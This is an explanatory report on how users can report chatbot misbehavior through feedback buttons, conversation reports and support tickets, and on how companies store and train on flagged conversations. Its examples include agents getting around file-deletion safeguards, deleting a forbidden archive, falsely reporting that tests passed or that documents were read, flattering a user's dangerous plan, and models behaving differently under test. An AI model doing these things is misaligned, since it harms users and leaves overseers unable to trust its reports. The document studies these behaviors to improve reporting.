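# Feedback buttons, conversation reports and support tickets as ways to report AI misbehavior

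## The three ways an ordinary user can report a chatbot

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer messages in ordinary language and increasingly carry out tasks, such as editing files or using websites. A chatbot's developer, the company that trains the model behind it, tries to shape how the model behaves but only partly succeeds. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to act, says that the company's training methods "remain imperfect and imprecise". Users therefore sometimes encounter misbehavior, meaning conduct by the model that its developer did not intend and would want to correct. A chatbot may deceive a user, take an action nobody authorized, or flatter or agree with the user at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy.

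A user who wants to tell the developer about a chatbot's misbehavior usually has three channels. A rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a similar one-tap reaction, to a model's response. A conversation report is a submission, through a menu or web form, in which the user states that a response or conversation is unsafe, illegal or against the rules. A support ticket is a message to the company's customer support by chat, form or email. Companies built ratings to measure product quality, conversation reports to feed content moderation, and support tickets to help customers with problems. Whether any of them works for reporting misbehavior depends on what the user can say, who receives it, and what response the user gets.

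### The 2022 invitation

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it encouraged users to flag problematic outputs through the interface, along with mistakes by the content filter that ran beside the model (OpenAI, 2022). The company was particularly interested in risks it did not yet know about and in harm that arose in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", when nobody was trying to break the system. It also offered up to twenty winners $500 each in API credits for describing "harmful or untruthful outputs" in a feedback form before the end of December (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Feedback Contest*, 2022). Three employees judged the entries, and a third of the score depended on whether an entry taught OpenAI something new.

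By February 2023 OpenAI had acknowledged that many complaints about biased or offensive outputs were valid and had "uncovered real limitations of our systems", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches initiative to improve ChatGPT after it went rogue* (2023). OpenAI did not specify in the quoted passage whether those complaints had come through the interface or from social media.

The contest form accepted free text, so a user could have described almost any misbehavior in it. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) traces how ChatGPT's feedback features later narrowed from free-text forms to text boxes, and then to single buttons that gather material for training.

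### Ratings

The user rates a response by tapping the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside it. Many products then offer a text box or a short list of reasons, which the user can usually skip.

Rating a response can give the company use of the whole conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as of August 2026, a rating allows the company to train its models on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, as of the same month, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation, including the user's style settings, when a user gives a thumbs up or thumbs down. This excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the chat. Anthropic may use this data to measure how well the service works, do research, study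 user behavior and train models.

Those are mostly a product team's purposes, and the design of the buttons fits them. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected user feedback, often through slightly modified generic satisfaction surveys or bug forms. The study also gave 13 eBay customers a prototype feedback tool and asked each to imagine a problem with an AI feature. Those who imagined an unhelpful answer went straight to the thumbs. Some who imagined a potentially harmful one skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it or reach customer support.

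Thirteen customers of one company is a small sample, but an earlier and larger survey points the same way. In May 2023 Cooper and Zafiroglu questioned 526 ChatGPT users, of whom 76 percent had given a thumbs rating and 29 percent had written a comment. Among the 152 who had written one, a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives. Most wanted to improve the product or report a fault. (The respondents were early adopters and do not represent ChatGPT's users as a whole.)

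A bare thumbs-down therefore contains very little information. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". That is probably true, but users can give the same rating to an invented legal citation and a dull birthday poem. A person or program has to read the conversation to tell them apart.

### Conversation reports

In ChatGPT, a conversation report starts from the same icon. According to OpenAI's instructions of July 2026, the user taps thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts. OpenAI does not state there how much of the conversation is sent with the report. Other material, including shared links (public copies of a conversation) and GPTs (customized versions of ChatGPT), has its own "Report" button. Anyone can report a shared link without signing in, according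 to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*

Users can also report content through a web form. On its undated *Report Content* page, OpenAI invites reports of "potential policy violations or illegal content" and asks for the material's web address. If the user thinks the material is illegal, OpenAI also asks for a detailed explanation and, where possible, the specific law. It warns that it may be unable to act without enough information. The French developer Mistral AI has a comparable form. According to its page *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, users must explain why the content breaks the law or the company's terms, choose a country, and give a name and email address unless the report concerns child sexual abuse material.

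These are practices of content moderation, the work social networks do when they take down posts, and regulation has encouraged them. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* presents the company's form for reporting illegal content as its way of complying with Article 16 of that law. The outcomes it lists are removal of the content, restriction, or "other appropriate action".

### Support tickets

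A support ticket starts in a help center. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* directs users to a chat bubble, where they talk first to a virtual assistant, and a human agent may join if the assistant cannot solve the problem. The user supplies most of the information in the ticket. OpenAI suggests including the account's email address and subscription plan, the time of the problem, the steps that led to it, the browser and device, and screenshots. The list mentions safety only for users who have themselves received a safety or policy flag from OpenAI's systems.

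At Anthropic, the user's plan determines whether a support ticket can reach a person. Anthropic's *How to get support* describes an AI support bot named Fin, which answers first. Individual subscribers and the owners of business accounts can get past Fin to a human team. Free users get Fin, the help articles, and help deleting an account when they cannot do it themselves. A free user who writes to support about a deceptive answer will therefore probably get a reply from Fin rather than a person.

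OpenAI also runs an automated phone line. According to OpenAI's *AI phone support*, the phone agent cannot file a report or transfer a caller to a person. OpenAI directs callers with account trouble to the support chat, and those with "policy violations, illegal content, legal requests, or safety issues" to the in-app reporting tool or the Report Content form. A safety problem with the model itself therefore goes through the same channels as an illegal image.

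### Misbehavior and policy-violating content

The shared path matters because the two problems need different remedies. Policy-violating content is text or images that break the law or the company's rules, whoever caused the model to produce them. For example, a teenager might have a chatbot write sexually abusive text about a classmate and then post a link to the conversation. If the classmate reports the link, a moderator can resolve the report by comparing the text with a rule, disabling the link and suspending the teenager's account.

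*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes AI coding agents that got around safeguards against deleting files, causing the loss of important files. A programmer who reports this through a form for illegal content has little to enter: no public web address, perhaps no offensive sentence from the conversation, and no law that is easy to name. OpenAI promises on its form to notify "the content owner" if it acts on a policy violation, but here the nearest thing to a content owner is the programmer.

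The available sanctions are also a poor fit. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists measures such as disabling the sharing of content, blocking search results, restricting GPTs and removing forum posts. These all act on material that people can see and leave the model unchanged. To correct the coding agent, somebody would have to reproduce the behavior, estimate how common it is and change the model or the software around it. A moderator who checks only whether the conversation breaks a rule could correctly close the report while the agent continues to delete files.

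The boundary is somewhat blurred. A chatbot that encourages self-harm unprompted has both misbehaved and produced forbidden text, so a moderator would have good reason to act. The label "Safety or Legal concern" is broad enough to cover deception. OpenAI also notes in its July 2026 instructions that a Model Quality team may review reported websites and other content and apply filters to stop ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources, which would correct the product's own behavior.

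A few routes suit misbehavior better. OpenAI's *Chat model feedback* form asks for examples where the company's models "did not meet your expectations" and tells users that submissions help its research team. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* gives an email address for safety issues, separate from the form for content that breaks rules or laws, and rightly asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. But the user has to know that the address exists, leave the chat and write up the case, which is much more work than tapping a thumb icon.

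### How a chat model is trained

The effect a report can have depends on how developers train a chat model. They begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet a dependable assistant. All later training is called post-training, which OpenAI describes as having two main steps.

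The first is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects examples of how a good assistant would answer, written by people or existing models, and trains the model to imitate them.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt. The training system scores each response and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This score is called a reward signal. Since people cannot score every response, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score from examples of human judgment. For the original ChatGPT, OpenAI had human trainers rank several responses to the same message, built reward models from those rankings, and used them to train the chatbot over several rounds.

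Developers now combine many reward signals. OpenAI lists several questions behind its own: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The weight given to each one matters a great deal. In the simplest arrangement the total is a weighted sum:

total reward = (weight₁ × signal₁) + (weight₂ × signal₂) + …

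Suppose a user makes a factual mistake and the model writes two replies. One corrects the user and scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for how much users like it. The other agrees with the mistake and scores 0.4 for accuracy and 0.9 for liking. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on liking, the correction wins by 0.82 to 0.50. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.62. (The numbers are invented; OpenAI gives no weights in its account.) Training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely, so the model can learn to flatter people without being told to.

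A user's message can therefore affect a model in two ways. Someone at the company may read it and change the example responses, the reward signals or the tests. The message may also become training data, possibly without anyone reading it, as when OpenAI turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward signal for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### Why reports from ordinary use matter

User reports can add to the testing developers do before release, partly because those tests do not look much like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes the usual test prompts as a mix of artificial, handwritten and real ones, which testers choose because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts are good for finding out how a model behaves under stress, but they give a poor picture of what it does day to day.

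The tests can also focus on the wrong kind of problem. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that the safety checks that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It had tests for deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. The company promised to start treating such behavior as a reason to block a launch, but acknowledged that its evaluations "won't catch everything".

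Tests can also miss misbehavior that is rare in any one conversation but frequent across all users. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in a million ordinary conversations. A random test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of including even one case. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's search feature alone averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the European Union over the six months to September 30, 2026. If each of them had one conversation a month, the same misbehavior would occur about 186 times a month. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, also warns that some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly.

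Developers can study ordinary use without waiting for complaints. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes taking a representative sample of real conversations, having the new model respond in them before release, and auditing the results for new kinds of misbehavior. This solves much of the problem of unrepresentative prompts, but an auditor sees only the transcript. If a chatbot says it has backed up a folder, the user, not the auditor, can open the backup and find it empty.

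Some users who notice AI misbehavior post the evidence publicly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for screenshots of conversations with AI systems and shared links to them. Among more than 183,000 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, they identified 698 incidents in which a system had apparently deceived someone, ignored instructions or otherwise acted against its user's or developer's intentions. This figure doesn't measure how often AI systems misbehave, because the researchers searched specifically for posts about such conduct and looked at only one website.

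## What the forms let a user say

Users who post a screenshot on X can describe the misbehavior however they like, but to report it to the developer they have to fit it into a menu or form. The options there affect what the developer learns.

### The current menus

Companies explain how to open these menus but seldom list every choice in them. OpenAI names one option in ChatGPT's thumbs-down menu, and Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* names one for the Gemini chatbot. *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*, a walkthrough by Guideflow, a company that makes interactive product guides, gives the wording of the two fields in Claude's feedback box but not the choices in its dropdown.

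Microsoft (2026) invites people who use its Copilot assistant with a personal account to send feedback about "harmful or unexpected content", without listing categories. In its Microsoft 365 office programs, Microsoft asks what went wrong after a thumbs-down. Meta mentions only "Like" and "Dislike" buttons for its assistant, Meta AI. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) documents a single reporting category for its chatbot, Grok. The eSafety guide *Grok*, from Australia's online safety regulator, describes a flag icon.

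| Product | Route and published labels | Free text | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in the chat | Thumbs-down, "Select an issue", "Safety or Legal concern" | Not specified; the user follows further prompts | OpenAI, undated |
| ChatGPT, web form | "potential policy violations or illegal content" | Yes | OpenAI, undated |
| Claude, in the chat | Thumbs-down, then a dropdown: "What type of issue do you wish to report" | Yes: "What was unsatisfying about this response" | Guideflow, March 2026 |
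| Claude, by email | "safety issues" | Yes | Anthropic, undated |
| Claude Code | /bug command, or a survey: "How is Claude doing this session?" | None in the survey, which takes 1, 2, 3 or "Dismiss" | Anthropic, undated |
| Gemini | "Bad response", then an optional reason such as "Offensive / Unsafe"; also "Report a problem" and "Report legal issue" | Yes, with exceptions for some accounts | Google, undated |
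| Copilot, personal | Feedback on "harmful or unexpected content" | Not specified | Microsoft, August 2026 |
| Copilot in Microsoft 365 | Thumbs-down, then a pane asking what went wrong | The pane asks for more information | Microsoft, undated |
| Meta AI, website | "Like" or "Dislike" | Not specified | Meta, undated |
| Grok, report menu | "Report Issue", "Non-consensual intimate content" | Yes, a brief description | xAI, May 2026 |
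| Grok, flag icon | Content that is "offensive or inaccurate" | Not specified | eSafety, before December 10, 2025 |
| Mistral AI | Web form with categories such as harmful speech, violence and terrorism | Yes, in two fields | Mistral AI, undated |

ChatGPT's "Safety or Legal concern" label could cover a chatbot that lies, but OpenAI presents the option as a way to report material that may break its Terms of Use or the law. The web form has much the same scope. Terms of use are mainly rules for customers, so a model that lies to its user has not obviously broken them. Anyone who submits the web form must attest that the report is "truthful, accurate, and complete", which may discourage a person who only suspects that the model misled them.

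In May 2023, according to Cooper and Zafiroglu, a thumbs-down opened a text box with checkboxes based on the idea that an AI system should be helpful, honest and harmless. By May 2024 users saw a list of categories instead. OpenAI also seems to have added an option for reporting laziness. In *ChatGPT-4 defaults to lazy*, a thread on the company's forum, a user said people could now select this as a reason, and took it as a sign that OpenAI was "taking this issue seriously".

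Claude's users can choose between an easy reporting route with vague wording and a harder one that mentions safety. The easy route is the thumbs-down button, which Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* suggests for telling the company that a response was "unhelpful", with email as an alternative. The harder route is the email address for safety issues, where Anthropic also invites complaints about safety mechanisms that get in a user's way. *Reporting Mechanism for Harmful Outputs*, by ConductAtlas, a third-party tracker of company policies, describes the address as a direct way to report harmful, biased or inaccurate outputs to Anthropic's Safeguards Team.

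Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem, which is hard for a user to provide. As Cooper and Zafiroglu point out, a chatbot's responses vary, so the same prompt will probably produce a different answer the second time. Even if a user copies out the conversation, the model may not misbehave again.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) encouraged users who saw a "surprising use" of that ability to react with the thumbs or press a "Give feedback" button. This invited users to report what the model did, whether or not its text was objectionable.

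Google has several ways to submit complaints. A Gemini user who clicks "Bad response" can choose a reason, write a comment and include uploaded files. People with school accounts, or work accounts that have Gemini Advanced, cannot add the comment or the files. Users can also send free text and a screenshot through "Report a problem" in the help menu. In its office programs, Google also offers "Report abuse" for material such as spam, fraud or illegal content.

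Microsoft's word "unexpected" is unusually broad, since it covers unauthorized actions. The controls are more conventional. Microsoft's *How can Copilot help you?* describes a flag icon below each response and a "Report" option in the app.

Meta has a form for reporting a source or link that Meta AI used in a response, and others for privacy complaints about photos and videos. MetaStoreHelp, a community manager on the company's forum, directed a user with a suspected bug to "Submit a report" in the app's settings and asked for enough detail to recreate the problem. Meta's *AI systems that generate text*, last updated in September 2023, tells readers to give feedback in the app if they see anything that concerns them.

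Mistral AI's form is the most demanding. Users must supply a web address, such as a link to a conversation in the company's chatbot, Le Chat. They must also describe what the content shows, who is involved and how it appeared. The company tells users who are unsure of the category to choose the closest one.

The narrowest categories mostly cover content that could injure someone or break a law. xAI has a category for sexual images made or shared without consent. Anthropic has a separate form for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that consistently get past a model's safety measures. The form covers only jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. None of the labels in the table names deception, sycophancy or unauthorized action.

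Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's computer, need somewhat different controls because the misbehavior may be an action rather than a response. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can send feedback with the /bug command, which can include a transcript of the session. The agent also displays the survey question from time to time. Anthropic calls the survey "a simple product satisfaction metric" and records only the number the user chooses or the fact that they dismissed the question, so a programmer who answers it after a serious incident tells Anthropic almost nothing about the incident.

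### Four invented cases

The large developers do not publish their complete lists in these instructions, so a smaller company's menu serves as an example here. MobileAction, an app-marketing company, describes its AI assistant's menu in *Give feedback on responses*. A user who dislikes a response must pick one of six topics. Three describe faults in the answer or the software: "Incorrect or incomplete", "Not what I asked for" and "Slow or buggy". The others are "Safety or legal concern", an option for complaints about style or tone, and "Other".

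(This isn't evidence of what ChatGPT's menu contains, although one label is almost identical.)

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is going to stop his heart medication and fast for two weeks, and the chatbot calls the plan brave and draws up a timetable. If his daughter later reads the conversation on his phone and wants to report it, she will probably choose "Safety or Legal concern" in ChatGPT or "Offensive / Unsafe" in Gemini.

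Both are sensible choices, and the developer should be able to learn from either that the answer was dangerous. Neither shows that the model was flattering him. A reviewer who sees a problem with medical advice might make the model more cautious about medication, but it could still praise someone for putting their savings into lottery tickets. To identify sycophancy, the reviewer would want to know how the model responds when somebody asks neutrally whether the plan is safe. The daughter could try that and describe the result in a text box, but the label alone gives her no reason to.

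A programmer asks an agent to repair a payment system and run the tests. The agent replies that every test passed, but its log shows that it never started them. The obvious category for reporting this is "Incorrect or incomplete", which also covers ordinary factual errors, such as a wrong date for the Battle of Hastings.

The two errors probably need different repairs. A model that gets a date wrong may need better information, while one that falsely reports finishing its work may have learned that claims of success earn high scores in training. The important evidence is also in the log, outside the reply. When a user submits a report on Copilot in Microsoft 365, Microsoft always receives the prompt and the response, but it collects the chat history and log files only with the user's permission. It warns that these logs "might be the only way to determine why" Copilot answered as it did.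 A user who declines to share them, for good privacy reasons, may therefore leave out the evidence needed to prove the error.

A user tells an agent to tidy a project folder and leave the archive alone, but the agent deletes the archive. The label "Not what I asked for" is correct, but it would also fit a minor error, such as a sonnet with thirteen lines. Another user might reasonably choose "Slow or buggy", and a Claude Code user would probably type /bug.

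A developer needs to know that the user had forbidden the deletion, which command the agent ran, whether it asked for permission first and whether the files were recoverable. The first three facts may be in the transcript, but probably only the user knows the last. Mistral's content form would be poorly suited to this report because it requires a web address. The user could create one by sharing the conversation, but would then be reporting the text of the chat as harmful content, when the harm was the deletion of files from a hard drive.

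A chatbot tells a user the wrong dose of a medicine. When the user objects, it apologizes and claims to have alerted its developer's safety team, though it has no means of contacting anyone.

The user here will most likely pick no category, because they believe that the chatbot has already filed the report, so the developer hears about neither the wrong dose nor the false claim that it was reported. A more suspicious user would pick "Incorrect or incomplete". Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* supports that approach, acknowledging that Gemini can misrepresent how it works and asking users who see such errors to click thumbs-down.

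People do ask chatbots about their own reporting tools. In *I'm confused about the thumbs up/down in regards to the following message*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, users could not tell whether a thumbs-down beside a policy warning meant that the warning was mistaken or that the content broke the rules. One of them asked ChatGPT and posted its explanation, which "cleared things up". The explanation may well have been right, but it came from the system whose behavior the button is meant to rate.

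### Short menus or specific ones

The usual argument for a short, generic menu is that more people will finish it. Cooper and Zafiroglu's data offer some support. Among respondents who gave thumbs ratings, 53.3 percent did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, while only 26.4 percent of those who wrote comments wrote them that often. People who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were also somewhat more likely to write comments, so a form that depends on writing will tend to overrepresent experienced users.

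However, these figures compare tapping with writing. They are a good reason to make the text box optional, but they are little evidence on whether a list should have six labels or nine. Effort is also not the only obstacle. Of the 78 respondents who had not used any of the feedback features, the largest group, about 35 percent, had not known that they could, and a shorter menu would not have helped them.

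Adding a few choices after a thumbs-down is also much less likely to lose feedback if the software saves the first tap. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, design guidance from Amazon, recommends following a thumbs-down with a question, a set of options and an optional text field. According to SAP's *Joule feedback*, closing the follow-up panel in the German software company's own assistant cancels the negative rating. Microsoft 365, by contrast, keeps the thumbs-down even if the user never presses "Submit".

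A more serious objection to specific labels is that users may misdiagnose the cause. A user who sees that a statement was false cannot see whether the model had contrary information. The agent in the second case might have tried to run the tests, received an empty result because of a software fault, and misread it as success. If the menu offered "Deception", some users would choose it for that error and others would choose it for every factual mistake.

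Even researchers working from written comments find these categories hard to keep apart. When Cooper and Zafiroglu sorted respondents' views on which feedback was most useful, they put "incorrect information" under technical issues, "hallucinations" under accuracy and "misleading" responses under social and ethical concerns. Users choosing a category on a phone will probably be no more consistent.

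A developer could avoid the problem by asking only for a thumbs-down and having a person or another model classify the conversation. This should work fairly well for the man with the heart medication, since the flattery is visible in the conversation. It works less well when the transcript omits the log, or when the damage happened outside the conversation. In those cases the user has information that no later reader can recover, and may provide it only if asked a suitable question.

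People also infer from the labels what kinds of complaint a company wants, as the forum user did from the option for laziness. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue more broadly that the design of the feedback features is part of the reason their respondents mostly wrote about performance, even though OpenAI asked for reports of risks and harms when it launched ChatGPT. Their survey cannot establish this, because many respondents already had experience with AI or data science and might have cared most about performance whatever the form looked like. Still, few people are likely to guess that "Safety or Legal concern" is the place to report an agent that lied about its tests.

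Generic feedback menus in technical products can easily leave out the AI's conduct. OpenRouter resells access to many AI models, and its *Report Feedback* includes the categories "Latency", "Incoherence" and "Incorrect Response". These are useful to an engineer and easy for a customer to judge, but none of them covers an agent that promptly and coherently does something forbidden.

The best compromise is probably for the form's options to name what the user saw and leave the diagnosis to the developer. "Agreed with me when it should have objected" describes sycophancy without requiring the user to know the word. "Said it did something it had not done" covers both the imaginary test and the imaginary report to the developer. The user can choose it without deciding whether the model intended to deceive anyone, and it remains accurate if the cause was a software fault. "Did something I told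 it not to do" covers the deleted archive.

Checkboxes would suit these labels better than a menu that allows only one choice. The daughter could then mark the conversation about heart medication as both unsafe and too agreeable. Cloudscape's guidance allows for this, but MobileAction permits only one topic.

More labels would still mean more reading, and some annoyed users would pick the most serious one. Developers can measure both problems with an A/B test that randomly assigns users to see either the generic menu or the same menu with the three extra labels. The developer could then count how many people in each group finished the form, and have reviewers check how often the conversation and logs supported the label the user chose.

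## Where a flagged conversation goes

A thumbs-down can give the company far more than a rating and a label. Suppose a woman is using a chatbot to help contest her dismissal. She has turned off model training and uploaded six documents, including her contract and a letter from her doctor. Forty messages in, the chatbot tells her it has read all six. She later discovers it never opened the doctor's letter, and taps thumbs-down under the false claim.

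What happens to her conversation depends on whether the chatbot belongs to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. (The rules below are for personal accounts. Business accounts have their own terms.)

### What the company receives

When someone submits feedback, OpenAI may use the entire conversation, so flagging one sentence in a conversation about an employment dispute may let the company use everything else in it. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on September 10, counts the act of submitting feedback as "usage data", along with information such as the features a person uses and the times they log in. The policy doesn't explain how OpenAI stores the conversation attached to that feedback.

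Anthropic also stores the whole conversation, though its privacy policy is now less definite about this. ConductAtlas compared the January and July 2026 versions and found that "we will store the entire related conversation" had become "we may store" it. The new wording was still there on September 12, according to ConductAtlas' *Feedback storage of full conversation*. In its August 2026 help article, however, Anthropic still told users that it "will store" the conversation. The new policy lets Anthropic keep less, but users should assume that it keeps the whole conversation.

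Google can collect more than one conversation. In answers to privacy questions that it updated on August 10 and publishes with Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company says that feedback from a user who has turned off the "Keep Activity" setting comes with the last 24 hours of that user's chats. It also comes with any content in those chats, such as uploads and data from connected apps. If the woman had asked Gemini about a rash that morning in a separate chat, her complaint about the documents would include the rash. (When Keep Activity is on, Google saves the user's chats and feedback to their account anyway.)

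The companies also differ in what they collect from connected services. Anthropic leaves the raw content out, so if the six documents had been in Google Drive, it might have only the chatbot's claim to have read them. Google's broader collection would give a reviewer more to check the claim against, but it could also include messages from other people, who never agreed to report anything.

### Whether the conversation stays linked to the user

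Before using feedback, Anthropic unlinks it from the user's ID, such as an email address. It also promises not to combine feedback with the user's other conversations. Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account.

As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* mentions chats that the company has "de-identified and disassociated" from an account, but only as an exception to its rule on deleting chats. OpenAI does not state there whether or when a rated conversation goes through this process.

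Unlinking a conversation from an account does not change its text. The woman's name is in her contract, and her former employer's name is probably in all six documents. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets. As of August 2026, Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* promises tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data" in chats that users have allowed the company to train on. Neither company gives an error rate for this filtering.

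Anthropic's promise not to combine conversations makes it harder to detect misbehavior that develops across many of them. A chatbot might spend three weeks encouraging a man's belief that he has disproved relativity. Each conversation may look like harmless enthusiasm, and the sycophancy becomes obvious only when someone reads them in order, which a reviewer who receives one rated conversation can't do. Google's 24-hour window would help a little but still miss most of the three weeks.

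### How long the company keeps it

As of July 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the clearest retention periods. Google gives a limit for reviewed feedback, and OpenAI's US privacy policy gives no limit for rated conversations.

| Type of conversation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat that the user deletes | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | Removed from back-end storage within 30 days, with exceptions | Deleted, except for chats that people have reviewed |
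| Rated chat | No specific period | 5 years | Up to 3 years once reviewed |
| Chat flagged by automated systems | No specific period | Up to 2 years; the classifier's scores up to 7 | No specific period |
| Date of policy | September and November 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 |

Rating a response can lead Google to keep the conversation for much longer. When Keep Activity is off, Google normally saves a chat with the user's account for 72 hours, but if the user sends feedback about it, Google may keep it for up to three years.

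Deleting a chat after flagging it may not remove the company's copy. Google states that deleting activity does not remove chats that human reviewers have already seen. Anthropic has separate rules for deleted chats and for feedback, and does not explain what happens when a user rates a chat and then deletes it. Anthropic probably keeps the feedback copy, since it unlinks feedback from the user's ID before using it.

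In July 2024, Anthropic still kept data from feedback and bug reports for ten years. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists a five-year period for feedback among changes that the company first announced for September 28, 2025, and later postponed to October 8. Anthropic therefore keeps a chat that a user has rated, even with a thumbs-up, more than twice as long as one that its automated systems have flagged for breaking its rules.

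There are reasonable arguments for storing complaints for a long time. A developer that discovers a new kind of deception in 2027 might want to search complaints from 2025 for earlier cases, and researchers can use old complaints to test whether a new model repeats an old mistake. None of the three companies gives either reason in these policies.

### Who may read it

As of October 2026, OpenAI allows only authorized employees and outside service providers bound by confidentiality to access user content. They may read it to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or troubleshoot the product, to handle legal matters, or to improve models "unless you have opted out". OpenAI logs every access and requires privacy training.

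Because the woman in the example has opted out, OpenAI's access rule appears to stop staff from reading her content for the last of those reasons, improving models. Yet OpenAI allows itself to train on the conversation she rated. The feedback exception may also apply to the access rule, or a reviewer might be able to read the conversation under "troubleshooting", but OpenAI does not explain how the two rules fit together. If it applies them literally, her complaint could influence a model without anyone having read it.

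When users allow training, Anthropic limits access to "a small number of personnel involved in model training" and unlinks the data from the user's ID before any review. It does not say whether the same people read feedback from users who refused training.

Google is the most direct about having people read conversations. It warns users that "specially trained teams" review feedback and the associated conversations, which it says is necessary to "identify, address, and report potential problems". In its general review of chats, Google's reviewers judge whether responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. This process is reasonable for catching misbehavior that is visible in the text, but a reviewer who sees only the chatbot's confident claim to have read six documents might well rate the answer as good even if it hadn't read them.

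Google's promise of anonymity has also become narrower. In March 2025, Google (2025) said it kept human-reviewed conversations separately and did not connect them to the user's account. By August 2026, it made that promise for reviewed feedback and for chats reviewed by service providers, but no longer for every reviewed chat.

### A rating can override the training setting

All three companies let users refuse to have their conversations used for training, and all three make an exception for feedback.

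As of November 2026, the FAQ in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* states that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides a user's choice to opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone".

Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on October 8, the company "will use" a user's material for training if the user gives feedback on it, even if the user has opted out of training. The terms also let Anthropic use the feedback itself "however we choose". At Google, turning off Keep Activity keeps a user's future chats out of training "unless you choose to send Google feedback".

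Feedback was already an exception at Anthropic in July 2025, when the company did not train on consumer conversations by default. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai* described a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as "explicit permission" to do so. Anthropic later began training on consumer chats unless users opted out. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, noted that the company could still process reported conversations after an opt-out, which means feedback now overrides a choice the user has already made.

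(ConductAtlas described the policy published in June 2026 as expanding these exceptions. Its own comparison of the texts shows nearly identical exceptions in the January version.)

The companies could defend this by pointing out that feedback is voluntary and that their published terms state the exception. A person who complains about a response presumably wants the company to do something about it, and training is one option. But a person can want a fault corrected without wanting their medical letter in a training dataset. The developer could investigate the woman's complaint, reproduce the fault with six invented documents, and train on those instead.

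As of August 2026, OpenAI may use support conversations to improve its models "if training is enabled in Settings". OpenAI's June 2026 version did not include this sentence. The condition implies that the opt-out applies to support tickets but not to ratings. The woman could therefore describe the false claim to customer support and keep her conversation out of training, though her message would first go to a virtual assistant that mainly solves account problems.

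OpenAI has another exception, unrelated to feedback. It may train on what users do in Daybreak, a limited-access program for sensitive cybersecurity work, even when they have turned training off. OpenAI says this training is meant to strengthen safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, and Anthropic does not train on incognito chats. Neither company explains in its training policy what happens if a user rates a response in one of these chats.

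### Ratings, reports and automated flags

"Flagged" can mean that a user rated a response, that a user submitted a conversation report, or that the company's own software marked the conversation as suspicious.

Ratings and reports are easy to confuse because they can begin with the same tap. In ChatGPT, the woman's thumbs-down becomes a conversation report if she continues through the menu to "Safety or Legal concern". The boundary is even less clear at Anthropic. *Report a Concern*, its page for Australian users as of January 2026, states that clicking thumbs-down on a response "will begin the reporting process", but does not explain what the user has to do next for the company to treat the complaint as a report.

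Different people may handle reports and ratings. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, as of June 2026, says that automated systems and "a trained team of experts" review users' reports of problematic content. It does not say this about ordinary ratings, so a user who only taps thumbs-down should not assume that a person will read the conversation.

Reporting also carries a small risk that rating does not. OpenAI warns that "manifestly unfounded notices" may lead to action against the sender. Anthropic may stop processing notices from people who frequently submit unfounded ones, after a warning. Both rules sensibly protect against people who use reports to harass others, and they are unlikely to affect someone who honestly misjudges a chatbot once, but they might worry a user who suspects deception and cannot prove it.

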